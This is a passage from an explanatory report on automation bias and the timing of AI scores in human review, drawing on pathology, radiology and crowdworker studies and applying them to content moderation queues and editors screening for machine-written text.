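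Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 abandoned answers by all 560 judgements and report an automation bias rate of about 7%. They note that an earlier review found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical fields. Dividing by all 560 makes the problem look small, because many of those judgements gave no opportunity for this error. An expert can abandon a correct answer for a wrong one only when the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. If there had been 140 such opportunities, for example, the rate would have been 27%. A rate based only on these opportunities is more useful to a moderation team that wants to know whether its reviewers can catch a classifier's mistakes.

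### Which reviewers follow the score

Ten of the 20 images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. The experts gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. They abandoned a correct verdict equally often, 19 times in each condition. Time pressure seems to have made these mistakes larger, since the average error was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, but there were too few cases to test this difference reliably.

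More experienced experts relied less on the AI. The researchers divided them into four groups, from under five years in the field to over fifteen, and measured reliance on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step up in experience went with a drop of about 0.06, so the predicted difference between the least and most experienced groups was about 0.18. The least experienced group had only two people. An older study that Rosbach and colleagues cite also found that less experienced physicians were more likely to change their diagnosis when a computer system disagreed.

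The analysis of experience measured how far people moved towards the AI's advice but didn't separate good advice from bad, so lower reliance doesn't necessarily mean better judgement.

Experts who had felt sure of their first estimate relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt sure while using the AI relied on it more. The experts' average confidence rose from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale once they had the AI's estimates. A moderator's certainty after seeing a high score may come partly from the score, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence that the score is right.

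A person's general opinion of AI also seems to matter. In Beck and colleagues' experiment on emissions figures, 1,230 of the crowdworkers had answered questions about AI and automation a week earlier. Those with less favourable views were more accurate. They accepted fewer wrong figures, although they also rejected more correct ones. Attitude to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. People who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable views.

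This is a reason to worry when the people who chose or built a classifier also check its output. It doesn't show that making people sceptical would make them accurate, because sceptics may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

The researchers also offered half of the participants a chance to win a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, but this had no consistent effect. The first three suggestions were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, which made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven. A reviewer who has just seen a classifier fail may therefore be no better at catching its next mistake, at least over such a short run.

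The third change, requiring participants to replace any figure they rejected, affected what they did but didn't clearly affect their accuracy. They accepted more wrong suggestions but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for people who could reject a figure without replacing it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for other factors.

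The balance between those two effects depends on how often the machine is right. Four of the seven suggestions used to measure accuracy were wrong. If nearly all of a site's flags were correct, making them slightly harder to override might prevent more mistakes than it caused. If half of the flags were wrong, as can happen when violations are rare, the same extra effort could leave many bad removals in place. A moderation team would need to know how accurate its flags are before requiring a written reason for every override.

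### Following wrong scores and neglecting good ones

The crowdworkers were far more likely to catch an error when they could check the suggestion. They caught 82% of the errors where the suggested figure had a wrong digit and about 77% of those where it came from the wrong year or category in the table, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

For one company, BlackBerry, the suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the different ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. The same pool of people accepted 69% of the wrong suggestions when the error depended on a rule. In both cases, they lacked the knowledge to check.

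A single habit can also produce both kinds of mistake. Suppose an editor judging how much of a story is machine-written always settles halfway between their first impression and the score.

| | Story A | Story B |
|---|---|---|
| Editor's first estimate | 40% | 40% |
| Classifier score | 0% | 80% |
| True share | 0% | 40% |
| Editor's final estimate | 20% | 60% |
| What went wrong | Moved too little | Moved too far |

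The weight on the score is 0.5 both times. The editor moves too little toward a correct score on Story A and too far toward a wrong one on Story B. If the magazine rejects anything above 50%, the second mistake gets Story B rejected. Telling the editor to give scores less weight would improve the estimate for Story B but worsen the one for Story A. To improve both, the editor would need some way to tell the two stories apart.

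The pathology results show signs of both over-reliance and under-response. The experts abandoned some correct verdicts after wrong advice, but they seldom changed a verdict when the AI disagreed with it. When the AI's estimate was more accurate, they still gave about a quarter of the weight to their own earlier answer. That is some evidence of under-response, although the experts couldn't know which answer was better.

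The weight people give to advice varies between studies. Rosbach and colleagues cite an average of about 0.3 for advice in general. For algorithmic advice, they cite about 0.45 in one study and 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk. These averages can hide mistakes in both directions. Even where 0.5 is the best weight, a group could average 0.5 while giving 0.2 to good advice and 0.8 to bad advice.

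An improvement in accuracy doesn't rule out under-response either. If people alone are right 70% of the time, the AI alone 90%, and people with the AI 80%, the score has helped them, but they would be more accurate if they adopted it every time. Evaluating the tool therefore requires comparing the assisted result with both people alone and the AI alone. Neither comparison shows how many correct verdicts people abandoned after seeing the score.

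### From tumour cells to comments and manuscripts

Wikipedia's volunteers were the only people in these studies doing their ordinary moderation work. The Wikipedia results are most relevant to sites where reviewers choose what to open, as many volunteer moderators do. When reviewers must decide every item in a queue, flags have less effect on which items they see but can still affect how closely they read. The Wikipedia figures can't show how much a flag would raise removals in such a queue.

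The pathologists and crowdworkers could, at least in principle, check their answers by counting the cells in an image or looking up the reporting rule. A moderator can sometimes check a flag too, for example by reading the whole comment and seeing that a flagged insult is a quotation. But the comment may not be enough when a flag depends on slang the moderator doesn't know or on a rule with many exceptions. The crowdworkers' results suggest that moderators would find wrong flags hardest to catch in these cases, and would also be more likely to dismiss correct ones.

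Editors who screen for machine-written text are in a weaker position than the pathologists. Someone could count the tumour cells, but a finished story contains nothing comparable to count. The author's drafts might help, but the editor often doesn't have them. Years of editing fiction may also give an editor little practice at recognising machine-written prose, whereas a pathologist who has examined tissue for years has practised the task in the experiment. An experienced editor might therefore resist a score as firmly as an experienced pathologist, but with less justification.

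The exact rates don't carry over to other classifiers and reviewers. The 7% figure, for example, depends partly on how often the AI was wrong when the pathologists were right. Rosbach and colleagues make the same point about their own results. The experiments were also short. The crowdworkers checked ten tables, while a moderator might use the same classifier for months and learn that it often misclassifies sarcasm or football chants. That experience could help the moderator spot a wrong score, or make it easier to dismiss a correct score on a football chant.

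## Whether delaying the score improves decisions

An editor who reads a story before seeing its score forms a first opinion without the score's influence. Whether this improves the decision depends on what the editor does when that opinion and the score disagree.

One way to delay a score is judgement-first review, in which the reviewer gives a provisional verdict before seeing the score. Another is a forced wait, in which the score appears after a pause of, say, ten seconds, and the reviewer doesn't have to commit to a verdict first. A third is a score on request, which the system shows only when the reviewer clicks for it.

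Each design has a weakness. A reviewer who records a verdict before seeing the score may defend that verdict afterwards. A reviewer who is forced to wait for the score may look at another window instead of reading the item. If reviewers have to ask for the score, those who are confident and wrong need it most but may never ask, because they see no reason to check.

Researchers call designs that delay AI advice cognitive forcing, because they push people to think about a case for themselves. Fogliato and colleagues summarise several experiments on them. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to answer first. Other researchers made advice available only on request, or used a "slow algorithm" that made people wait while it loaded. With these designs, people performed better and relied less on the AI, but they took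 longer, trusted the AI less and were less willing to work with it.

Two other experiments in the same summary found less benefit. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen had crowdworkers make their own predictions before seeing an algorithm's, and overall accuracy rose only marginally. Fogliato and two other colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2021 and found no anchoring and no difference in performance.

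Showing a score only on request may suit moderators who dislike interruptions, and those who ask for one have a reason to look at it. Mayer, in *Please Don't Turn Me Off*, observes that people routinely turn off AI advice, particularly when they didn't ask for it.

### Judging X-rays before seeing the AI's answer

Most of these experiments used laypeople, who have no working habits to disrupt. Fogliato and colleagues instead tested 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, on a version of their usual job. Each radiologist made 1,320 decisions, judging which of 33 possible findings were present in each of the same 40 dog X-rays. An AI gave each finding a confidence score and flagged those scoring 60% or higher.

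Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's figures and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight first gave their own answers for the whole image, then clicked a button to see the AI's answers and could change any of their own. The correct answers came from 10 to 13 radiologists who had read the images earlier. A finding counted as present if at least half of them had marked it. To make the task difficult, the researchers chose many images on which those earlier readers had disagreed.

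| | AI alone | Radiologists who saw the AI at once | Radiologists who answered first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Absent findings marked as present | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Share of marked findings that were present | 52% | 42% | 39% |

The differences between the two groups of radiologists are too small for a study of this size to confirm. Both groups were also less accurate than a radiologist who marked every finding as absent would have been. Only 91 of the 1,320 findings were present, so that radiologist would have been right 93% of the time.

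The order had a clearer effect on agreement. Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings when they saw the AI's answers from the start and on 89% when they answered first. Of the findings that the AI flagged, the first group marked 71% as present and the second group marked 65%.

The effect was larger close to the AI's threshold. Radiologists who saw the AI's output at once marked 20% of findings as present when its confidence was between 55% and 59%, and 48% when it was between 60% and 65%. Among those who answered before seeing it, the share rose from 25% to 40%. They hardly ever changed an answer after seeing the flags, so their rise probably occurred mostly because findings above the threshold were easier to see. The flag's effect would then be about 13 percentage points, the difference between the two groups' rises.

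Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The answers are most reliable for findings on which radiologists seldom disagree. When the AI was right about one of these findings, radiologists who saw its answer at once were right 96% of the time, compared with 94% for those who answered first. When the AI was wrong, those who saw its answer at once were right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for those who answered first.

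So answering first lowered accuracy by two points when the AI was right and raised it by four when the AI was wrong. If these differences held elsewhere, answering first would produce more correct decisions only with an AI that was wrong more than a third of the time. This threshold is rough at best, because the 66% figure alone has a standard error of four points. In one exception to the pattern, radiologists who answered first missed 8% of the findings that the AI correctly flagged, while those who saw the flag at once missed 11%.

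The AI's flags mostly affected how radiologists judged non-critical findings. Radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately marked 76% of flagged non-critical findings as present, compared with 65% for those who gave their own answer first. For findings that needed immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating. If moderators behave similarly, an early score would influence their verdicts on mild insults more than those on credible threats.

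The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers. They revised about 5% of the answers that differed from the AI's, mostly by adding a finding it had flagged.

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers didn't take longer than the others, which surprised the researchers. The two groups averaged 189 and 191 seconds per image. But individual averages ranged from just over a minute to more than six, so a comparison of 19 people could easily miss a moderate delay. Those who answered first also often spent little time on the AI's answers once they appeared.

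The participants who judged first felt that the AI slowed them down. On average, they rated it 2.5 out of 7 for making them faster, compared with 4.2 from the other group. They found it useful for 17% of images, while the other group found it useful for 36%. This gap in usefulness was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and reached 30 for the last five. A moderation team that introduced judgement-first review might therefore see little resistance in the first week and much more later.

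Radiologists also said they would seek second opinions more often when they saw the AI's answer early, an advantage that the accuracy figures don't reflect. When they marked a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, they said they would ask a colleague in 11% of cases if they had seen the AI's answer at once, and in 6% if they had answered first. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. The sample was small and some radiologists never asked for a second opinion, but an early disagreement seems to have made some of them doubt themselves enough to seek help.

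### The same radiologists in both orders

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), eight radiologists looked for prostate cancer in MRI scans over two rounds. In the first, each radiologist diagnosed 75 cases, seeing the AI's answer after each diagnosis and then giving a final one. In the second, at least 30 days later, each diagnosed 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start. Fifty cases appeared in both rounds. The correct answers came from biopsies, which are more reliable than a vote among radiologists.

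| On the 50 shared cases | Accuracy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 62.5% | 81.2% |
| Radiologists who diagnosed first, then saw the AI | 65.7% | 85.9% |
| Radiologists who saw the AI first | 64.7% | 87.5% |
| AI alone | 70.0% | 93.8% |

The AI helped in both rounds, and the order made no significant difference to accuracy. However, the comparison can't separate the effect of the new order from the effect of feedback. Before the second round, the researchers showed each radiologist how accurate they and the AI had each been and whether the AI's advice had helped. All the radiologists also tried the new order second.

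Unlike the veterinary study, this one found that diagnosing first took longer. On the shared cases, radiologists took a median of 145 seconds when they diagnosed first and 116 seconds when they saw the AI's answer first. Practice may explain some of the gap, since they already knew the software by the second round. But within the first round, looking at the AI's answer and reconsidering added about 21 seconds to the initial diagnosis.

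On average, the radiologists disagreed with the AI on 22.6 of the 75 cases in the first round and changed their diagnosis in 4.6 of those. This rate of about 20% is four times that of the veterinary radiologists, possibly because the radiologists had a single diagnosis to reconsider, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 answers for each image.

The accuracy figures also show roughly how well the radiologists chose which diagnoses to change. The radiologists were right on about 47.4 cases before they saw the AI's answers, and the AI was right on 52, so the AI must have been right in about 13.6 of the disagreements and the radiologists in about 9. The radiologists' final diagnoses were right on about 49.7 cases. If they changed their minds only when the AI disagreed, about 3.4 of the 4.6 changes corrected a mistake and 1.2 introduced one.

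The radiologists switched to the AI's answer in about 25% of the disagreements where it was right and 13% of those where it was wrong. They had some ability to tell good advice from bad, but they used it in very few cases. Settling every disagreement correctly would have made them right on 61 of the 75 cases, or 81%. They were right on 66%, and would have done better by adopting the AI's answer every time.

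Diagnosing before seeing the AI's answer may have helped the radiologists as a group. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final diagnoses in each round. In the first round, when the radiologists diagnosed first, the vote was right 73.3% of the time and the AI 69.3%. In the second, when they saw the AI's answer first, the vote was right 75% of the time and the AI 76%. Seeing the AI's answer first might have led more of the radiologists to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the vote corrected fewer of them. However, the two rounds used partly different cases, and few platforms could assign eight people to one post.

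### Which disagreements to concede

Suppose a moderator judges 80 of 100 posts correctly without help. The classifier gets 90 right when its score is turned into a verdict at the threshold, and its mistakes are unrelated to the moderator's. Both are right on 72 posts and both are wrong on 2. They disagree on the other 26, where the classifier is right on 18 and the moderator on 8.

| How the moderator settles the 26 disagreements | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
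|---|---|
| Never revises | 80 |
| Tosses a coin | 85 |
| Always follows the score | 90 |
| Always picks the right side | 98 |

Delaying the score has the same effect as hiding it unless the moderator sometimes switches to the classifier's verdict when they disagree. If the moderator switches on a share *a* of the 18 disagreements where the classifier is right and a share *b* of the 8 where it is wrong, the number of correct verdicts is 80 + 18*a* − 8*b*.

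At the prostate radiologists' rates of 25% and 13%, the moderator would reach about 83 correct verdicts, which is better than without the score but worse than by tossing a coin. To beat the classifier, the moderator has to be much more discerning. For example, conceding 75% of the 18 posts and 25% of the 8 would give 91.5 correct verdicts.

Delay tends to lower both shares, so it helps only if it saves more correct verdicts than it loses. Suppose that a moderator who sees the score at once adopts it on two-thirds of the posts where only the classifier would have been right, and on half of those where only the moderator would have been. Suppose too that judging first halves both shares. The result depends on how good the classifier is:

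| Correct verdicts out of 100 | Classifier right on 90 | Classifier right on 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderator sees the score at once | 88 | 77 |
| Moderator judges first | 84 | 79 |
| Moderator never sees the score | 80 | 80 |

With the better classifier, a moderator who judges first corrects six fewer wrong verdicts than one who sees the score at once, but keeps two more correct ones. With the weaker classifier, judging first works better than showing the score at once, but not as well as showing no score. Judging first ranks second with both classifiers. That could make it a sensible choice for a site that doesn't know how accurate the classifier is on its own posts, because it limits the damage from a bad score while keeping some of the benefit of a good one.

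Delaying the score ranks first only when moderators are selective about when they defer to the classifier. If the moderator with the weaker classifier deferred on half of the 14 posts where only the classifier was right, and on only an eighth of the 24 where only the moderator was right, the total would rise to 84, more than any arrangement in the right-hand column achieves. A site could test whether its moderators are this selective by recording their provisional and final verdicts on posts with known answers.

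Real reviewers and classifiers often make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer disagreements to settle. Given their accuracy, the prostate radiologists and the AI would have disagreed on about 45% of cases if their mistakes had been unrelated, but they disagreed on 30%, probably because some cases were hard for both. Changing when reviewers see the score can't help when they and the classifier reach the same wrong answer.

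### Why first verdicts stick

Reviewers who reach a provisional verdict before seeing the score can become anchored to it. Fogliato and colleagues suggest this may happen because people value a decision more once they have put work into it, feel uncomfortable holding two conflicting views, and look for evidence that they were right. The paper also cites research in which people who reversed a decision felt more regret afterwards, even when the change had improved the outcome.

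Reopening a finished case also takes effort, because by the time the score appears, the reviewer has stopped thinking about the item and has to recall the details to check whether the score is right. A moderator with hundreds of posts waiting may find it easier to confirm the first verdict and move on.

Professional pride could make this worse. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced physiatrists (rehabilitation doctors), argues that late advice prompts doctors to compare it explicitly with their own judgement. A contradiction can then feel like a threat, particularly to senior experts whose standing depends on deciding independently. If the same is true in moderation, the most experienced moderators might be the hardest to persuade when the score is right.

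A moderator who keeps their first verdict after seeing the score may have good reason to. If they have read the whole thread, they may know that an apparent threat is a line from a film, and the score gives them no useful new information. But they might keep a careless verdict just as firmly.

Because of these problems, Fogliato and colleagues suggest improving the immediate display instead. The system could require radiologists to write down a reason or ask a colleague when they reject a confident AI answer on a critical finding. They also suggest having people look first at the findings where the AI is least certain, or return later to only those where they disagree with the AI. Requiring a written reason could make agreeing with the AI easier than disagreeing, as extra work did for Beck and colleagues' crowdworkers. Returning later to the disagreements avoids that problem because agreeing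 with the AI doesn't save work at the time of the first verdict.

### Reading the evidence before the summary

A score is a kind of summary, and reviewers could see it before or after reading the item. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar choice with 278 online participants and four products sold on Amazon. Participants read a product description, then saw either an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, or the reviews followed by the summary. They rated the product on a five-point scale at each stage.

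The researchers wrote positive and negative versions of each summary and paired them with positive or negative reviews. The summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when they read it before the reviews and about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had roughly the same influence in either order. When the two conflicted, the reviews moved people more.

This is a reason to have moderators read the item before they see the score. It also suggests that reading the item can undo some of a score's early influence. But the survey showed everyone both sources, and a moderator who sees a score of 0.95 may not finish reading the comment.

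Participants were poor judges of what had influenced them. In about 28% of cases, they ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summary, even though the summary had changed their rating more.

The researchers reversed the summaries without regard to how good the products were, so the experiment had no correct answers and measured influence rather than accuracy. If a summary is right and the four reviews are unusual, a reader who discounts the summary ends up with a less accurate opinion of the product.

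Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, tested how the timing of a misleading number affects people's estimates. They asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and showed them a number that was clearly too high or too low either before or after some background information. Estimates were closer to the misleading number when it came first. On a scale where 0 means the estimate equals that number and 1 means it is as far from that number as the truth is, the average was 0.51 when the number came first and 0.68 when it came later.

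The direction of the effect fits the idea that numbers have more influence when people see them early, but the paper deserves little weight. It reports a standardised effect of 0.52, while its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.79. Participants also gave no provisional answer, so the experiment can't show how people respond when a number contradicts a verdict they have already recorded.

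### What reviewers learn along the way

The order may also affect how skilled reviewers become. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) explores this with a mathematical model of one person and one AI handling 25 equally common types of case. The AI always solves 20 types and never solves the other 5, its blind spots. The person can initially solve 10 of the 20 and 1 of the 5, so they would be right 44% of the time without the AI.

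Heydari compares a workflow in which the person uses the AI's answer with one in which they attempt each case before combining their answer with the AI's. A person who meets an unfamiliar type of case has a 50% chance of learning it if the workflow gives them the opportunity. Heydari assumes that people can learn the types the AI can solve in either workflow, but can learn the types it can't solve only by attempting cases independently and getting feedback.

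After 30 cases, the person's expected accuracy without the AI is 62% if they saw the AI's answer first and 69% if they attempted each case first. Either way, they know about 14.5 of the 20 types the AI gets right. The whole gap comes from the types the AI always gets wrong, where a human reviewer is most useful. The person knows 1 of these in the first workflow and an average of 2.8 in the second.

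Whichever workflow a person starts with can then appear to be the right one. The model includes a small penalty for the effort of each independent attempt. An independent attempt on the next case is worth that penalty after 30 independent attempts, but not after 30 cases led by the AI, because the person then knows too little about the AI's blind spots. A manager who tested both workflows only on people who had started with AI-led cases might conclude that judging first was a waste of time.

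These results follow from the assumption that people learn the AI's blind spots better when they judge first. If they learned them equally well while using the AI's answers, the gap would disappear. The best workflow for the next case also reversed in only 23 of the 135 combinations of learning rates and costs that Heydari tried. The model shows how judging first could build skill but provides no evidence that it does.

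Some evidence from education suggests the same. Heydari cites a field experiment in which students did better while they could use an ordinary chatbot interface, but later, without it, did worse than students who had never had it. A version that acted more like a tutor largely prevented the harm. The experiment compared kinds of help, so it doesn't show what would happen if the same help arrived later.

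The main obstacle in moderation would be a lack of feedback. A moderator who wrongly removes a joke learns from the mistake only if someone tells them about it, for example after a successful appeal. Without that feedback, moderators who judge posts before seeing the score may just practice making the same error.

### What this means for moderators and editors

Most experiments on timing have been in medicine. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, for example, compares physicians who receive AI advice together with the clinical information, physicians who receive it after an initial diagnosis, and a control group. No published experiment seems to vary when working moderators or editors see a score. Deodhar and colleagues varied the hints that their video moderators saw, but didn't ask them for a provisional verdict before showing the hints.

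The medical results may carry over better to slow reviews than to quick ones. A moderator who spends 20 seconds on a comment has less time to form a considered opinion than a radiologist who spends two minutes on an image, so the moderator may record a provisional verdict that is little more than a guess, and then defend it. Recording that verdict also takes up a larger share of a short review, which matters when staff are already behind.

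An editor may spend ten minutes on a story, so recording a verdict before seeing the score adds relatively little time. The record is useful even if the score doesn't change the editor's mind. If the editor in the earlier example had written "decline, flat prose" before opening the detector's score of 62%, the magazine would at least know that the score hadn't caused the rejection.

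## When flags arrive faster than people can review

Recording a verdict before seeing the score may take a moderator only a few seconds. On a busy site, that delays every post later in the queue, and the classifier's decision on each post stands until someone reviews it.

### Four kinds of delay

The classifier usually scores a post in a fraction of a second, but the post may then wait minutes or days for a reviewer. The reviewer may see the score immediately or only after giving a provisional verdict. The law may also set a deadline for removing the post. Shortening one of these times doesn't necessarily shorten the others; a faster classifier, for example, doesn't reduce the wait for a reviewer.

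Suppose a comment arrives at 9 a.m. and the site hides it within a second because a classifier scores it 0.85. A moderator opens it at 6 p.m., reads it without seeing the score and approves it. The moderator's judgment was independent, but the comment had already been hidden for nine hours. If its readers would have arrived evenly over the first 12 hours, three-quarters of them missed it. The site may still record this as a correct decision because the final verdict was right.

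Until someone reviews a flagged post, whatever the site does with it serves as the decision. The site can hold the post before publication, hide it afterwards, put a warning label on it or leave it up. Holding and hiding mainly hurt people whose acceptable posts the classifier flagged by mistake. Leaving posts up exposes readers to real violations for longer. A label lets people read the post, but they also see that it was flagged as a possible violation.

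### A queue with little slack

Suppose a site flags 800 items a day and has four reviewers, who each spend six hours a day reviewing. That gives them 86,400 seconds, or 108 for each item. If a review takes 100 seconds on average, they can clear 864 items a day.

A queue forms even when the team can review more items than arrive, because flags come in bursts and some reviews take much longer than others. If the team can clear *m* items a day and *n* arrive, a standard formula gives the average time from flag to verdict as 1/(*m* − *n*) working days. The formula treats the team as one very fast reviewer and assumes that arrivals and review times vary randomly.

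| | Flags a day | Items the team can clear | Average time from flag to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews take 100 seconds | 800 | 864 | About 6 minutes |
| 5% more flags | 840 | 864 | 15 minutes |
| A provisional verdict adds 30 seconds | 800 | About 665 | Keeps growing |

In the last row, the backlog grows by about 135 items a day. The 30 seconds for a provisional verdict is an assumption and may be too high, since the veterinary radiologists who answered first took no longer than the others. But this team has only eight seconds to spare on each item, so it would fall behind even if a provisional verdict took ten seconds.

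Delays rose similarly steeply in Facebook's simulation of its own review system. Makhijani and colleagues tested a plan to move one queue of posts to reviewers in Texas, who had 1,660 hours available. The plan would have raised their work from 1,601 hours to 1,653. That increase of only 3% cut their spare time from 59 hours to 7, and the average time from a post entering the queue to a final decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

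The six-minute figure also applies only if all flags arrive while the team is at work. If the 800 flags arrive evenly around the clock and all four reviewers work the same six hours, 600 items are waiting when they start. They need nearly five and a half hours to catch up, and the average item waits almost nine hours. If they worked back-to-back shifts instead, with one reviewer always on duty, the average wait would fall to about 23 minutes with no extra staff. Few sites get flags so evenly, but the example shows that scheduling can matter more than review speed.

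### Ways to catch up

A team that has fallen behind can raise the threshold, shorten its reviews, rank the queue or review only a sample. These choices produce different mistakes. Suppose half of the 800 flags are right, the team has time to review 650 properly and judges all of those correctly, and the 150 flags with the lowest scores are 30 violations and 120 acceptable posts.

| Response | Violations that stay up | Acceptable posts that stay hidden |
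|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to drop the 150 lowest-scoring flags | 30 | 0 |
| Review the highest scores first and leave the last 150 hidden | 0 | 120 |
| Review 650 at random and leave the rest hidden | 0 | 75 |
| Review 650 at random and publish the rest | 75 | 0 |
| Shorten every review, and get 5% of verdicts wrong | 20 | 20 |

Raising the threshold works fairly well here because most of the flags it drops were wrong. It may also suit volunteer moderators. Lai and colleagues note that catching every toxic comment is often a lower priority for people with little time. But a higher threshold may let a serious threat through without review if the threat uses slang the classifier doesn't recognize.

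Ranking by score works badly in the second row because the site hides posts while they wait. Reviewers spend their time confirming flags that were probably right, while the people whose posts were probably fine wait longest. If the site left flagged posts up, the same ranking would make sense. The last 150 would stay up, including 30 violations, as if the site had raised the threshold. A team needs to decide what happens to waiting posts before deciding how to rank them.

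Reviewing a random sample of flags produces more mistakes than raising the threshold, but it shows the team how often its flags are right. Reviewing only the highest scores would make the classifier look better than it is. A team could use a small random sample to measure accuracy and handle the rest of the queue another way. It would also need to check some unflagged posts for violations the classifier missed.

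The 5% error rate for shorter reviews is invented. The real rate would depend on how people use a score when they have to hurry.

### How people use advice in a hurry

In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked 47 crowdworkers to predict whether students would pass a class, using ten facts about each student and an AI's prediction. The participants practised on 15 cases, then judged 36 more with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. In eight of the 36, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other cases, they disagreed about 10% of the time, however long they had.

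More time therefore seems to have helped people reject bad advice without making them reject advice in general. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the data fit an increase of anywhere from 1.5 to 27 percentage points over the 15 extra seconds. The researchers had told participants that the AI was 85% accurate, but the predictions they saw in the main test were right only 58% of the time.

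A team that can't give everyone more time can move time from easy cases to hard ones. Rastogi and colleagues tested this with 479 more crowdworkers. One group had 25 seconds when the AI was unsure and 10 when it was confident. Another group had the same schedule and also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high. Two comparison groups had the same average time, one with a fixed 17.5 seconds per case and the other with either 10 or 25 seconds, assigned at random. A fifth group had 25 seconds for every case and no AI.

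All five groups were right about 61% or 62% of the time overall. The clearest difference was in cases where the AI was unsure and wrong:

| Group | Correct when the AI was unsure and wrong |
|---|---|
| Fixed time | 36.4% |
| Random time | 36.2% |
| More time when the AI was unsure | 37.5% |
| More time, with the AI's confidence shown | 43.8% |
| No AI | 61.8% |

Extra time made almost no difference unless people also knew that the AI was unsure. The experiment had no group that saw the AI's confidence without the change in timing, so seeing the confidence may account for most of the improvement. Even with the best arrangement, people were far less accurate on these cases than those who never saw the AI's answer. For a moderation team, that suggests hiding uncertain scores could help more than giving reviewers longer to think about them, at least where the reviewers know something the classifier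 doesn't. In the experiment, the researchers gave people three facts that the AI lacked.

The timing also seems to have unintentionally lowered agreement with the AI's confident predictions. People who had 10 seconds for these predictions, with no explanation, agreed with them 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with fixed or random time. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these participants came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest predictions. A moderator who mostly sees a classifier's hardest cases might also wrongly come to distrust it.

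Time pressure also affects the choice between score-first and judgement-first review. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues had online participants solve logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of puzzles, a weaker but acceptable one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Some participants saw its recommendation with the puzzle, and others answered before seeing it. The researchers created time pressure with a 60-second on-screen countdown, though participants could keep working after it reached zero.

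In the first experiment, 159 participants worked both with and without the timer. In both conditions, those who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation took about 17 seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw it at once. They also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations (42% versus 56% with the timer running). The timer didn't clearly increase over-reliance, perhaps because people who had worked against the clock stayed fast after it disappeared.

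The second experiment avoided this problem by assigning each of its 316 participants to only one condition. Time pressure clearly increased over-reliance among people who saw the AI's recommendation immediately. Without pressure, answering before seeing the recommendation took no longer and made no clear difference to over-reliance. With pressure, people who saw the recommendation immediately worked faster and over-relied on it more often than those who answered first, but they were about as accurate. Accepting the AI's good recommendations quickly seems to have made up for accepting its bad ones.

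Score-first review can help a hurried team review more items at the same accuracy, if the classifier is good enough, but it also makes the classifier's mistakes harder to catch. The team's figures may improve because the queue gets shorter and reviewers agree with more of the flags, even as the reviewers become a weaker check on the classifier.

The participants were laypeople doing unfamiliar tasks. The pathologists in the earlier study gave the AI slightly more weight under a countdown, but they didn't abandon correct verdicts more often. Swaroop and colleagues also cite research in which time pressure sometimes made people rely less on advice they received after giving a first answer, depending on the task and when the pressure began.

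### Choosing which posts people review

A site can send fewer posts to reviewers instead of rushing every review. The usual method is selective automation, in which the site removes posts that score above one threshold, publishes those that score below a lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng (2024) argue in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (later retitled *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*) that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time.

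First, the thresholds stay the same when the queue gets longer or reviewers go home. Second, they usually depend on the average harm expected from a type of post, but harm can vary a lot within a type. Suppose every post of one type is slightly harmful, while posts of another type are either very harmful or very valuable. The site sends the first type to reviewers because it is close to the borderline, but they always reach the same verdict. The second type may look safe on average, so the site publishes all of it unread, although a reviewer could have picked out the harmful posts.

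Lykouris and Weng's algorithm instead weighs the benefit of reviewing a post against the current queue. In its simplest version, the system already knows how harmful each type of post tends to be, and it works in three steps:

1. The system keeps or removes each new post at once, choosing whichever is expected to do less harm. This decision stands unless a reviewer reverses it.
2. It estimates how much harm that decision would do, if nobody reviewed it, over the time people are likely to view the post. It multiplies this by a fixed weight and sends the post to the review queue if the result is at least as large as the number of posts of the same type already waiting.
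3. When choosing the next post to review, it multiplies the number waiting in each type by how quickly reviewers can handle that type. It then picks the oldest post from the type with the highest result.

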